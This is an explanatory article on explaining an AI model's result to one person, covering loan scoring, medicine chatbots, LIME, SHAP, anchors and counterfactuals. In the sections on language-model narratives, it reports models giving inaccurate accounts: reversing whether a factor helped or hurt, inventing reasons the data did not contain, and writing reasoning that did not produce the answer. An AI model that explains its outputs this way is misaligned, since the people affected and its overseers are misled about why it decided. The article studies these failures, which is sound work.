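# Explaining an AI model's success or failure to an individual user

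## What does it mean to explain one user's result?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of these systems learn their own rules from data, and the rules are often too numerous and complex for anyone to read, even the engineers. Some XAI methods produce model-level explanations, which describe how a model behaves across many inputs and many people. A user-level explanation is addressed to one person and describes why a system gave that person a particular result. Technical papers mostly call these "global" and "local" explanations, respectively.

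In one example, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank enters her details into a scoring model, a program that uses the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely a new one is to repay. Her score falls below a cut-off, so the bank turns her down. She is an affected person, someone about whom a system decides, whether or not she operates it. In a second example, a man asks a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, whether he can safely take two medicines together. The answer is yes, with a paragraph of reasons. He is not a pharmacist and has no way to check the answer.

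### Three meanings of "why"

Either of them may ask why the system produced this output. That is a question about cause and effect in the system, and it has an answer whether the output was good or bad. The evidence is the system's behaviour, such as what it outputs when someone changes the savings figure on the loan application and runs the model again, or what happens inside the model as it produces the result. Answering the question doesn't require knowing whether the applicant would have repaid. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing software, go further. They argue that correct answers should play no part in testing an explanation, because checking it against what the model should have done measures people's expectations of the model.

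Or they may be asking why the output was right or wrong. The model's behaviour alone cannot explain that, because an error is a mismatch between the model and the world. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) formalise this in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. Let f(X) be the true answer for an input X and g(X) the model's answer. The error z(X) is 1 where f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 where they agree. Explanation methods mostly draw on g, so an explanation can improve a reader's grasp of g, but not of f or z unless the reader brings some knowledge of the task. A pharmacist who reads the chatbot's reasons may spot a false one, but the man with the medicines cannot, so the reasons don't help him judge the answer. In their experiments, people agreed with the model more often when they could not use their own intuitions on the task, and also when the explanation fitted the intuitions they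 had. Chen and colleagues treat these results as support for the theory, not as a direct test of it.

It can also be hard to find out whether a result was correct. A refused loan applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the bank may never learn that it made a mistake. Language models add another difficulty because they can answer the same question differently on different tries. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) therefore defines one measure of success on a single question as the probability that an answer sampled from the model is correct. A wrong answer to a question the model nearly always gets right needs a different explanation from a wrong answer to one it nearly always gets wrong. The same paper predicts success using probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity before it answers. The probes are trained on questions with known answers, so even this method depends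 on knowledge from outside the model.

A user may also suspect that the system serves her worse than others. Settling this requires other people's results, not just her own file. Suppose that changing only the applicant's recorded race would have turned the refusal into an approval. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) argues that this gives her grounds to challenge her own refusal, but does not by itself show that the model discriminates against the group as a whole. Conversely, a model with similar results across groups may still have wronged an individual member of one group. For the man with the chatbot, the equivalent evidence would be its answers to many people who ask the same thing but write differently.

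Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes similar distinctions in its guidance to organisations. *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation, including one for the reasons behind a decision, one for safety and performance, and one for fairness, which includes information on how similar people fared. On performance, the ICO acknowledges that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual, and asks for test results and a clear statement of uncertainty instead.

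### When a true account of the model is no answer

Suppose the bank's model awards up to 70 points for income and up to 30 for savings, that applicants are spread evenly over both ranges, and that the bank lends at 80 points or more. Income then matters most across all applicants. One applicant earns enough for the full 70 points but gets only 5 for savings, so she scores 75 and is refused. A pay rise would not have helped her, because she already had every point that income could give, but another 5 points for savings would have got her the loan. It is true that income matters most to the model overall, but this doesn't help her, and if she takes it as the reason she was refused, she may look for a better-paid job.

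With a model this small, the bank could print the whole points table, and she could work out from it the explanation that the summary leaves out. But many models combine their inputs in ways that no such table can capture, and then any general account short enough to read is a summary. An explanation of one result can also fail to explain the model as a whole. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) uses a loan model in which income is enough to explain one applicant's decision, in the sense that others with the same income would probably get the same decision at any age. Income alone may still explain little of the model's behaviour over the whole population, if outcomes there depend on combinations of features.

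An applicant who asks "What is the most important factor?" could be asking about her own result or about applicants in general. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a conversational guide to credit-score explanations that is instructed to treat the question as being about the person's own score if that is what they are discussing. The chart that answers it compares the person's details with those of an average applicant. According to the instructions, it does not show how important each factor is across applicants.

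Microsoft applies the distinction in *Make clear why the system did what it did*, one of its guidelines for designers of AI products, which allows either kind of explanation and encourages designers to mix them. For the user-level kind, Microsoft recommends a layout that visibly ties the explanation to one decision, for example by placing the two side by side, and warns against designs that imply the same explanation holds for other decisions. It also warns against explaining a decision in which the system has low confidence, and advises designers to communicate the uncertainty instead. That advice suits the man with the medicines, who mainly needs to know how far to trust the answer, but it would serve the loan applicant badly, because she still wants to know why she was refused even if the decision was borderline.

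A bank may also answer her by citing its model's track record. Huang and Grote class this as justification, which concerns whether the bank can defend using the model on all applicants. Establishing this takes statistical expertise, and the burden of proof lies with the developers and the bank. However good the record is, she cannot learn from it what happened in her case. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, sees consumers as left with two poor kinds of disclosure, either a bare notice that an AI system was involved or a set of formulas and weights with no link to their situation.

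Other people need a general account of the model. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the audience for explanations into four groups. Developers want to find and fix faults. Operators, such as bankers and doctors, use the outputs to make decisions. Validators, such as auditors, check fairness and compliance with rules. Subjects, such as patients or customers, want to understand or contest what happened to them. The paper matches model-level methods to developers and validators, and user-level methods to operators and subjects.

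This works as a rule of thumb, but what a person wants to know matters more than which group they belong to. Chen and colleagues point out that a loan officer mainly wants to know the truth (will this person repay?), while an applicant may care more about the model's decision rule, and especially its errors, so that she can appeal. They suggest that patients care more about the truth. The man with the medicines is in the patient's position, so he cares how the chatbot arrived at "yes" mainly because it helps him judge whether "yes" is correct.

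Sometimes an affected person asks a model-level question. A musician whose songs reach few listeners on a streaming service wants to know why the service rarely recommends them, not why one listener was offered something else. In *Why didn't more people see it?*, Varasteh and Burke (2026) trained a second model, easier to inspect, to predict how widely three recommendation systems would show each item. It accounted for 83 to 93 per cent of the variation. On the music data, a single factor accounted for 60 to 70 per cent, which no explanation of a single recommendation would have revealed. In two of the three systems, that factor was the item's existing popularity.

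### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of either kind can be false. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how well it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg did much to separate the two terms, which earlier papers had often conflated. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because legal consequences depend on it.

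A correct answer doesn't show that the reasons given with it are the ones that produced it. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that two medicines are safe together, and gives as its reason that they act on different organs. The model may have answered "yes" because its training text often mentioned the two names together in reassuring sentences. The answer would then be right, but the account of how the model reached it would be false. This can happen because many routes lead to the same answer. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, compare it to drawing curves through a single point, since infinitely many explanations fit one decision but only one matches the process behind it.

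A model's decision alone does not reveal the reason for it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that score people. The models were of different mathematical types but made identical predictions, and their explanations credited different features in more than a third of cases. In the paper's example, two models rate the same defendant high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions in one, with 38 per cent of the credit, and age in the other, with 42 per cent. The interpretation of this result is open to dispute, though the point holds either way. One common test of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg describe it, assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, an explanation method that treats the two models differently has failed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* takes the difference to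 be real and to lie in the models.

When a language model explains its answer, the explanation is also generated text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the same process generates both the answer and the explanation, without access to any record of how the answer came about. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that even a valid written proof need not be the computation the model performed, and cites experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still got accurate final answers. Conversely, Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a wrong answer can come with a faithful account of how the model went wrong. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) describes a similar problem in people, citing psychological research in which participants gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes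 the experimenters had secretly altered.

Jacovi and Goldberg think readers can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also think an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the outputs with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresented how the model worked. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions about faithfulness can change with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because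 a simplification always loses something, so they prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must always be faithful. When a household robot puzzles its owner, Sheh and Monteath would accept an explanation the owner is likely to understand in place of a true one, as long as it fits the behaviour the owner will see. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they require the real reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The loan applicant's case supports their view. If the bank blames her savings when the model refused her because of her postcode, she may save for a year and be refused again.

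### Where an explanation can fail

Faithfulness is only one requirement for a successful explanation. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue that the model must also predict accurately, the explanation method must give an account that is relevant as well as faithful, and the reader must understand that account and use it properly. Their typology sorts the failures found in earlier research by whether they arise in the system or in the user.

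If the model's prediction is wrong, Bove and colleagues call the explanation misleading, however well the explanation method worked. That description fits the case of the man with the medicines, where a fluent paragraph makes a dangerous "yes" more convincing. It fits the loan applicant less well, because if the bank refused her by mistake, she needs a faithful account of that mistake. A wrong prediction makes an explanation misleading only for a reader who takes the explanation as a sign that the prediction is right.

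An explanation method can fail by being unfaithful to the model. Contradictions can also appear within one explanation, between the explanations of two similar cases, or between two methods applied to the same case. These are harder to interpret. Two neighbours with almost identical finances may receive different reasons because the method relies on random sampling, which is a defect. This may also happen because the model's output changes abruptly near their figures, in which case the different reasons are faithful. Two methods may disagree because each defines "importance" differently. An organisation that wants to hide an unfair decision can exploit this by picking the explanation that suits it.

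Even when the model and the explanation method both work properly, an explanation can be unhelpful or misleading. It may take the wrong form. At a design workshop for a diagnostic tool, many doctors wanted alternative diagnoses to consider, but the tool gave them a list of influential factors. An explanation may also conflict with what an expert already knows, leading the expert to doubt an accurate prediction. Readers also have biases. They tend to find longer explanations more plausible, and an explanation of any quality can raise their trust. Microsoft similarly warns in its guideline that the mere presence of an explanation can lead people to rely on a system when it is wrong.

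These failures overlap, and someone who sees only the end product will struggle to tell where the problem began. Bove and colleagues therefore want developers to check faithfulness first, which they can do without recruiting users, because a study of how well applicants understand their explanations is of little use if the explanations are false.

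## How is a model's score turned into reasons a person can read?

A scoring model outputs a number, and a bank that refuses an applicant has to turn that number into reasons. It can first compute how the score or the decision depends on the details in her application, and then have a person or a program put the result into words. Both steps involve choices that the applicant never sees, and different choices can give her different reasons for the same refusal.

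A small example shows how the computation works. Let income I and savings S each be low (0) or high (1), and let the score be

score = 20 + 30I + 10S + 20IS

The last term adds 20 points only for people who have both. The bank approves anyone who scores 50 or more. It compares each applicant with a reference population. In that population, low and high values are equally common and income is independent of savings, so each row of this table covers a quarter of the people.

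| Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 20 | Refusal |
| Low | High | 30 | Refusal |
| High | Low | 50 | Approval |
| High | High | 80 | Approval |

The applicant scores 20, below the average of 45, because her income and savings are low. Four popular ways to explain her result are LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations. They all use the model's outputs for altered versions of her application, without requiring anyone to understand the model's inner workings.

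### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it on the reasoning that a model may be too complex to summarise as a whole and still behave simply near one input. The procedure makes many altered copies of the input, runs the original model on each, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

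L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f is the original model, z is an altered copy of the case being explained and π(z) is the copy's weight, so L measures how badly g reproduces f near that case. Ω is a penalty for g's complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make g a weighted sum of at most K features.

The loan example has only four possible applications, so all four can serve as copies. Suppose the applicant's own application has a weight of 1, the two that differ from it in one respect have a weight of 1/4 each, and the one that differs in both has a weight of 1/16. The best-fitting sum then adds 34 points for high income and 14 for high savings. For this applicant, raising income alone actually adds 30 points, and raising savings alone adds 10. The fitted figures are higher because a weighted sum cannot represent the 20-point bonus separately, so the fit spreads part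 of it over the two features. If all four applications have equal weight, the figures become 40 and 20. Whoever sets up LIME chooses how fast the weights fall, and that choice changes the explanation the applicant reads. If K is 1, her explanation leaves out savings.

Real applications have too many possible variants to list, so LIME samples them at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's results.

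Even so, a rough explanation of a single prediction can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94 per cent of posts not used in training. LIME showed that for one post the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

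An explanation is limited to the vocabulary its designer chooses. For text, LIME reports which words mattered, even if the model works with lists of numbers that encode the words. For pictures, it reports which patches mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone runs through the whole picture.

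### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the gap between one person's score and the average score among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for the division from game theory, where the Shapley value shares out a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For a model with d features, the share of feature j is

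φ(j) = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of features that leaves out feature j, and |J| is the number of features in the set. The term v(J) is the average score when the features in J are fixed at the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the reference population.

SHAP starts with the average score, which is the best guess at the applicant's score when nothing is known about her. It then reveals her features one at a time and records how much the guess changes when feature j is added. The change can depend on which features are already known, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. The factorials in the formula give the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in J come before j.

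With two features there are two orders. If income comes first, it lowers the expected score from 45 to 25, and savings then lowers it to 20. If savings comes first, it lowers the expected score from 45 to 35, and income then lowers it to 20. Income moves the score by −20 in one order and −15 in the other, which averages to −17.5. Savings moves it by −5 and −10, which averages to −7.5. The two averages add up to −25, the full difference between the average score of 45 and her score of 20.

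Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy. They proved that only one additive division satisfies it along with two further conditions: a feature missing from the input gets no credit, and a feature's share may not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy or the condition on changing shares. In the loan example, LIME's fitted sum with the unequal weights is 19.2 points, but the applicant scored 20. The proof shows that SHAP is the only method that follows all these rules, but it doesn't establish whether a refused applicant needs an explanation that does.

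The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so general-purpose software usually approximates it. A common shortcut treats the features as independent. If income and savings tend to rise together, the shortcut still gives full weight to combinations of the two that hardly anyone has.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is enough, with high probability, to fix the model's output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed these rules partly because a LIME explanation gives no sign of how far from the original case it still applies. Two quantities describe a rule A that holds for the case x:

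- precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for a random case z that satisfies A
- coverage(A) = the probability that a random case satisfies A

A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a set level, 95 per cent in the paper. Of the anchors it finds, the method chooses the one with the largest coverage. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, estimating each candidate's precision from random samples and keeping the best few for the next round.

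For the loan applicant, the anchor is "income is low". Everyone with a low income is refused, so the anchor's precision is 100 per cent, and it covers half the population. "Savings are low" has a precision of only 50 per cent, because people with low savings and high income get their loans.

Savings had a SHAP value of −7.5 but is not in the anchor, because SHAP was used to explain the score and the anchor to explain the decision. At a cut-off of 50, income alone determines who gets a loan. If the bank applied SHAP to the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), income would get −0.5 and savings 0. A letter that gives low savings as her second reason for refusal would therefore be wrong, even though low savings did lower her score.

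Ribeiro and colleagues tried anchors on loans from Lending Club, an American lending website. One rule predicted a bad loan for anyone with a FICO score, a standard American credit score, of 649 or less. Another predicted a good loan for scores between 649 and 699 if the loan was between $5,400 and $10,000. Cases near a cut-off produce longer and more awkward rules. A different model gave one man a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his race, age band and occupation, so a reader learns little from it except that the case was borderline.

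Anchors also work on text. In one test, a system that answers questions about pictures had replied "dog" when asked which animal a photograph showed. The anchor was the word "What". The system kept answering "dog" as long as the question contained that word, even when it was a nonsensical question about a toenail in a flowchart. Someone could reduce a chatbot's replies to yes or no and run the same test on the one that told a man he could take two medicines together. If the words "Can I take" produced a yes whatever medicines followed, he would have good reason to disregard the answer.

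### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

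They find the change by solving an optimisation problem. If x is the real application and y′ is the score it would need, the method looks for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the real application. The method solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the altered application scores close enough to the target. For the loan applicant and a target of 50, the answer is high income with savings unchanged. Raising savings alone would leave her score at 30. Raising both would also get her the loan but would change more than necessary.

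The explanation depends mostly on d, the measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely people's values vary, and adding up the results. A £1,000 change in income then counts for little if incomes vary by tens of thousands. Using this distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the resulting sentence short.

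They tested several distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam mark. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam mark of 48 and an above-average prediction, and they looked for changes that would have made the prediction average. With ordinary squared distance and race held to its two permitted values, the method proposed a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the recommended distance, for the same student and model, it left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam mark to 32.4.

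For the two Black students in the same table, the recommended method changed the exam mark and also changed their race to white. The students can't change their race, but they can contest its effect on their scores. An applicant who wants advice may need a different counterfactual from one who suspects discrimination, and Wachter and colleagues often favour giving people several.

The method also assumes that features change separately. But a better-paid job may reset the applicant's years with her current employer, which the model might also score. Wachter and colleagues accept this simplification deliberately, because accurate causal models are hard to build and because one use of a counterfactual is to help people spot an error in their file, where it is reasonable to imagine that a single entry is wrong.

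### An attribution is not the effect of a change

LIME and SHAP are both feature attribution methods, since each gives every feature a share of the credit or blame. The four results for the applicant are answers to different questions, even though they look like competing answers.

| Method | Result for the applicant | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Income 34, savings 14 (with the unequal weights) | The slopes of a simple model fitted near her application |
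| SHAP | Income −17.5, savings −7.5 | Her gap from the average score, shared between the features |
| Anchor | "Income is low" (precision 100%, coverage 50%) | A condition that is enough for a refusal |
| Counterfactual | High income, savings unchanged | The nearest application that the bank would approve |

The SHAP values differ from the points she would gain by changing her income or savings, so they can mislead her if she reads them as advice. Low income lowered her score by 17.5 points, but a high income would add 30 and get her the loan. Regaining only 17.5 would take her to 37.5, which is still a refusal. High savings would add 10 points, not 7.5, and she would still be refused. Raising both would add 60 points, although the two SHAP values come to only 25. The figures differ because SHAP measures from the average of a population in which half the people already have high incomes,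 while a change starts from her own score.

Even the sign of a SHAP value can mislead people about which way to change a feature. Suppose a score peaks for people with three credit cards. An applicant with one card gets a negative SHAP value for her number of cards, and an applicant with six may get the same value. A second card would raise the first applicant's score, but a seventh would lower the other's.

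In interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, four of nine people with no training in machine learning mistook the size and sign of a SHAP value for evidence of what would happen if the feature changed. Seven made the reverse mistake with a counterfactual, assuming that the features in the smallest change that would alter the model's output were the most important.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that for complex models, these results mostly reveal little or nothing about how the model treats other people.

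### Which reasons, and compared with whom?

A model with twenty features produces twenty SHAP values, and few applicants would read a letter with twenty reasons, so explanations usually include only the highest-ranked features. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) prepared explanations for 400 people who had received unfavourable predictions about credit, employment or education. Their models used between 6 and 26 features, and they kept the three with the largest absolute SHAP values.

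Ranking features only by the size of their SHAP values can leave out the reasons for the decision. One model assigned students to remedial classes if it predicted at least a 10 per cent chance that they would fail. For a third of these students, the top three features all counted in the student's favour, so the list was faithful to the SHAP values but did not explain the remedial classes. Listing only the features that counted against the person would avoid this, but then a refused applicant would not learn which parts of her record had helped her.

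The reasons a person sees also depend on the method used to rank them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared SHAP with LIME on a model that predicts loan defaults. The two methods' lists of the ten most important features had eight in common, but two random lists of ten from the model's 17 input columns would share about six. Agreement on the order was weak enough to be due to chance. Pratama and Tseng put the two methods' scores on a common scale, averaged them and passed on the top four features. Because the methods agreed so little on the order, an applicant's fourth reason could easily have ranked fifth and been left out.

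A lender that leaves some reasons out of an explanation can measure how much is lost. *NEURON* (2026), a system that writes explanations of clinical predictions, reports that the features mentioned in its text account for 94 per cent of the total SHAP values. By the same measure, a letter to the loan applicant that mentioned only income would cover 17.5 of the 25 points, or 70 per cent.

The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Compared with the whole population, the applicant has SHAP values of −17.5 for income and −7.5 for savings. Compared with approved applicants, whose average score is 65, her values are −35 and −10. Compared with one person who has high income and low savings and only just gets a loan, they are −30 and 0, so savings is no longer a reason. Each set is correct for its own comparison, but the applicant has to guess which comparison was used if the letter omits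 it.

The written explanation may also add a comparison with other people. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave their language models the average values for accepted people, and one explanation contrasts a loan applicant's 48-month repayment period with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. An average is not a cut-off, and the model might have approved him at 36 months, but he could naturally conclude from the explanation that he should ask for 18.

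Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, describe six ways to word an explanation of a decision such as a refused loan. One lists all the causes. The others compare the applicant with a hypothetical version of herself, with herself at an earlier time when the outcome was different, with someone who got the opposite result, or with people who got the same result (in a short and a full version). Comparing her with her past self explains why the bank refused her this year when it lent to her last year, but doesn't help someone who has never had a loan. In their survey, no type of comparison was best for everyone.

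### Standard phrases

The simplest way to turn the chosen features into text is to attach a fixed phrase to each. *Explainable Recommendation* (Zhang and Chen, 2020) traces this practice in recommendation systems back to the 1990s and gives examples such as "users that are similar to you loved this item". Wachter and colleagues also generated their counterfactuals from a template, with slots for the feature, its new value and the resulting score.

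A template can't produce a made-up reason, and a lender can check every sentence in advance, but the explanation loses detail. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) gives the example of a hospital's risk model in which the bar for earlier admissions is labelled "+0.78". In plain language, this becomes a statement that past hospital visits were the strongest factor. The patient can understand that, but it no longer shows how strong the factor was, how close the second one came, or whether it raised or lowered the risk.

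Phrases with a built-in direction can also be false. "Your income is too low" assumes that the model always treats more income as better. In Pratama and Tseng's model, SHAP values for income were split almost evenly between positive and negative, with the more common sign in only 53 per cent of cases. Such a split is natural when some applicants earn more than average and others less, so it isn't a fault in the model. But the choice of phrase has to depend on the applicant's own value for a feature, not just on the feature's name.

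The German credit data that Van den Bulck and colleagues used contain odder cases. Having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both counted in applicants' favour. Anyone who wrote the phrases from common sense would say that both counted against them.

Grouping columns into a single reason also loses information, though less noticeably. Pratama and Tseng's 17 columns came from 11 pieces of information about each loan, because some items, such as the loan's purpose, take up several columns. A phrase like "the purpose of your loan" has to cover all of that item's columns, and their positive and negative values can cancel out in the total.

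### Letting a language model write the account

Language models can turn the same numbers into prose. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes two ways a lender might use one. The model can translate a ranking that SHAP or another method has already computed, or it can infer a ranking itself. Translation is safer because anyone with the table of numbers can check the text against it.

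Van den Bulck and colleagues tested how well five language models could turn SHAP values into written explanations. Each prompt described the data, explained what SHAP values mean, listed the person's details next to the averages for accepted people, and gave the top three features with their values. It asked for an explanation of up to 250 words. All five models mentioned nearly all of the top features and usually stated the person's details correctly. They made more mistakes about whether a feature raised or lowered the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this right 98.6 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 94.4 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for Ministral 14B and 71.2 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

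In 86 per cent of these errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods and find two causes. Sometimes the language model follows a common assumption instead of the number. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years' experience always counted in the employee's favour, but in 37 of 39 cases GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage, writing that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. At other times the numbers include no reason for the decision, so the language model makes one up. Some students who had never failed a class were told that their record showed past difficulties. Because the list had been cut to their top three features, all favourable, the language model had no unfavourable feature to cite.

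Pratama and Tseng found a similar failure even with a restricted prompt. They gave Microsoft's Phi-2, a small language model, the four main factors with their signs and asked for two or three sentences without numbers or jargon. In the case they audited, the text reversed the direction of three of the four factors. One case from a small model can't show how often this happens, but it supports their conclusion that a lender should check the generated text rather than rely on careful instructions.

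*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes one such check. A language model extracts the rank, sign and value of each feature mentioned in a draft. The system compares these with the SHAP table, and a second step looks up the correct entries and sends back corrections. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a similar extraction to score their texts. They checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

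A check of this kind compares the text with the table, so it cannot catch errors in the table or test claims for which the table has no entry. Suppose an explanation correctly gives low savings as a point against the applicant, then adds that people without savings tend to miss payments when their car breaks down. The sign, rank and value are all correct, but SHAP computed nothing about cars or missed payments. The language model added that claim. Researchers value these texts over plain lists partly because they link causes and effects in a story, but those links can't be checked against a SHAP table.

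Length limits also distort the explanation, because anything the language model adds leaves less room for the rest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained law school rejections, it sometimes added an assurance that race and gender had played no part. Texts with this assurance mentioned 10.7 per cent of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6 per cent in texts without it.

### Tailored explanations and conversations

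A language model can write the same explanation differently for different readers. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) does this for mortgage approvals, using short accounts written for a particular audience instead of a list of feature scores. An underwriter and an applicant could get different texts about the same decision. If both texts draw on the same computed reasons, they differ only in order and wording.

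Tailoring can also change the reasons themselves. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. They then instructed a language model to use the cues those people mentioned, such as personal detail and believable emotion, to explain a fake-review detector's results. In a test with 166 participants, people found these explanations more understandable, satisfying and persuasive than highlighted words.

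Those ratings measure plausibility. The cues came from readers, so an explanation could point to a lack of personal detail when the detector had relied on something else. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They judge an explanation by whether it fits the way people reason about reviews, and they argue that highlighted words, though closer to the computation, often mean nothing to the reader. A plausible explanation may be enough for someone deciding whether to believe a product review. But a loan applicant who plans to spend a year acting on an explanation needs one based on what the model actually computed, put in terms that are as easy to understand as possible.

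A conversation lets readers tailor some of the explanation themselves by asking questions. In a case study in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), a refused applicant asks a chat system why, and learns that her credit score of 580 was the most influential factor, with a SHAP value of −0.35. She then asks what would have happened with a higher income. Her income has a SHAP value of −0.25, but that doesn't show what the model would have predicted if her income were higher. The system has to run the loan model again with a higher income. If it infers the prediction from the −0.25 instead, it makes the same mistake as the people in the *Explanation Navigator* interviews.

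*Explanation Navigator* describes a system built to avoid this. A language model interprets the user's question, but ordinary programs compute every explanation from the scoring model. The first version only matched each question to a suitable method. In the interviews, this did not reliably correct people's misreadings, because the system didn't tell them why the first chart could not answer their question. The final version therefore checks whether the chart on the screen can answer the question. If it can't, the system tells the user why and then presents an explanation that can.

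In an online experiment with 316 people, those who had only a SHAP chart and a short note answered 49.3 per cent of questions about new charts correctly. People who had earlier used a chat system that pointed out the chart's limits scored 61.5 per cent, and people who had used the full system scored 76 per cent. No one could use the chat during the test. The right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", but accuracy on the other four also rose, from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent, which suggests that people had not just learned to choose that answer. Ordinary applicants might not get the same benefit, because participants had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice cases.

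Conversation also makes it harder to tell a computed reason from an improvised one. Mathur and Desai imagine a traveller who asks a chatbot why it recommended a destination. It answers that it favoured places with family parks because he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. The answer sounds right because he did mention both, but he cannot tell whether those remarks shaped the recommendation or whether the chatbot picked them out afterwards. The man with the two medicines has the same problem if he asks his chatbot a follow-up question. The loan applicant's chat at least has a separate scoring model behind it, which a program can run again with a different income, while the medicine chatbot may simply generate more text.

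## What does an explanation of one decision say about other cases?

A refused loan applicant who acts on an explanation will reapply with different details, so she relies on it for a case the bank has not yet scored. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her, in a counterfactual explanation, that her balance is too low and that she should raise it to $14,000 before she reapplies.

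She makes a plan. If she can get her salary up to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and reach $14,000 at the age of 34. In doing so she is likely to assume three things:

- **Monotonicity:** a balance above $14,000 would also get her the loan, as would a higher income on top of it.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** $14,000 will still be enough when she is two years older and her other details have changed a little.
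- **Stability around the input:** the advice suits similar people. Applicants aged 30 to 35 who earn $45,000 to $55,000 and have less than $5,000 would also get the loan if they saved about $10,000 more.

The bank's letter supports none of these. It is true of only one application, from a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $14,000 in her account. She can't submit that application because she will be 34 by the time she has saved the money.

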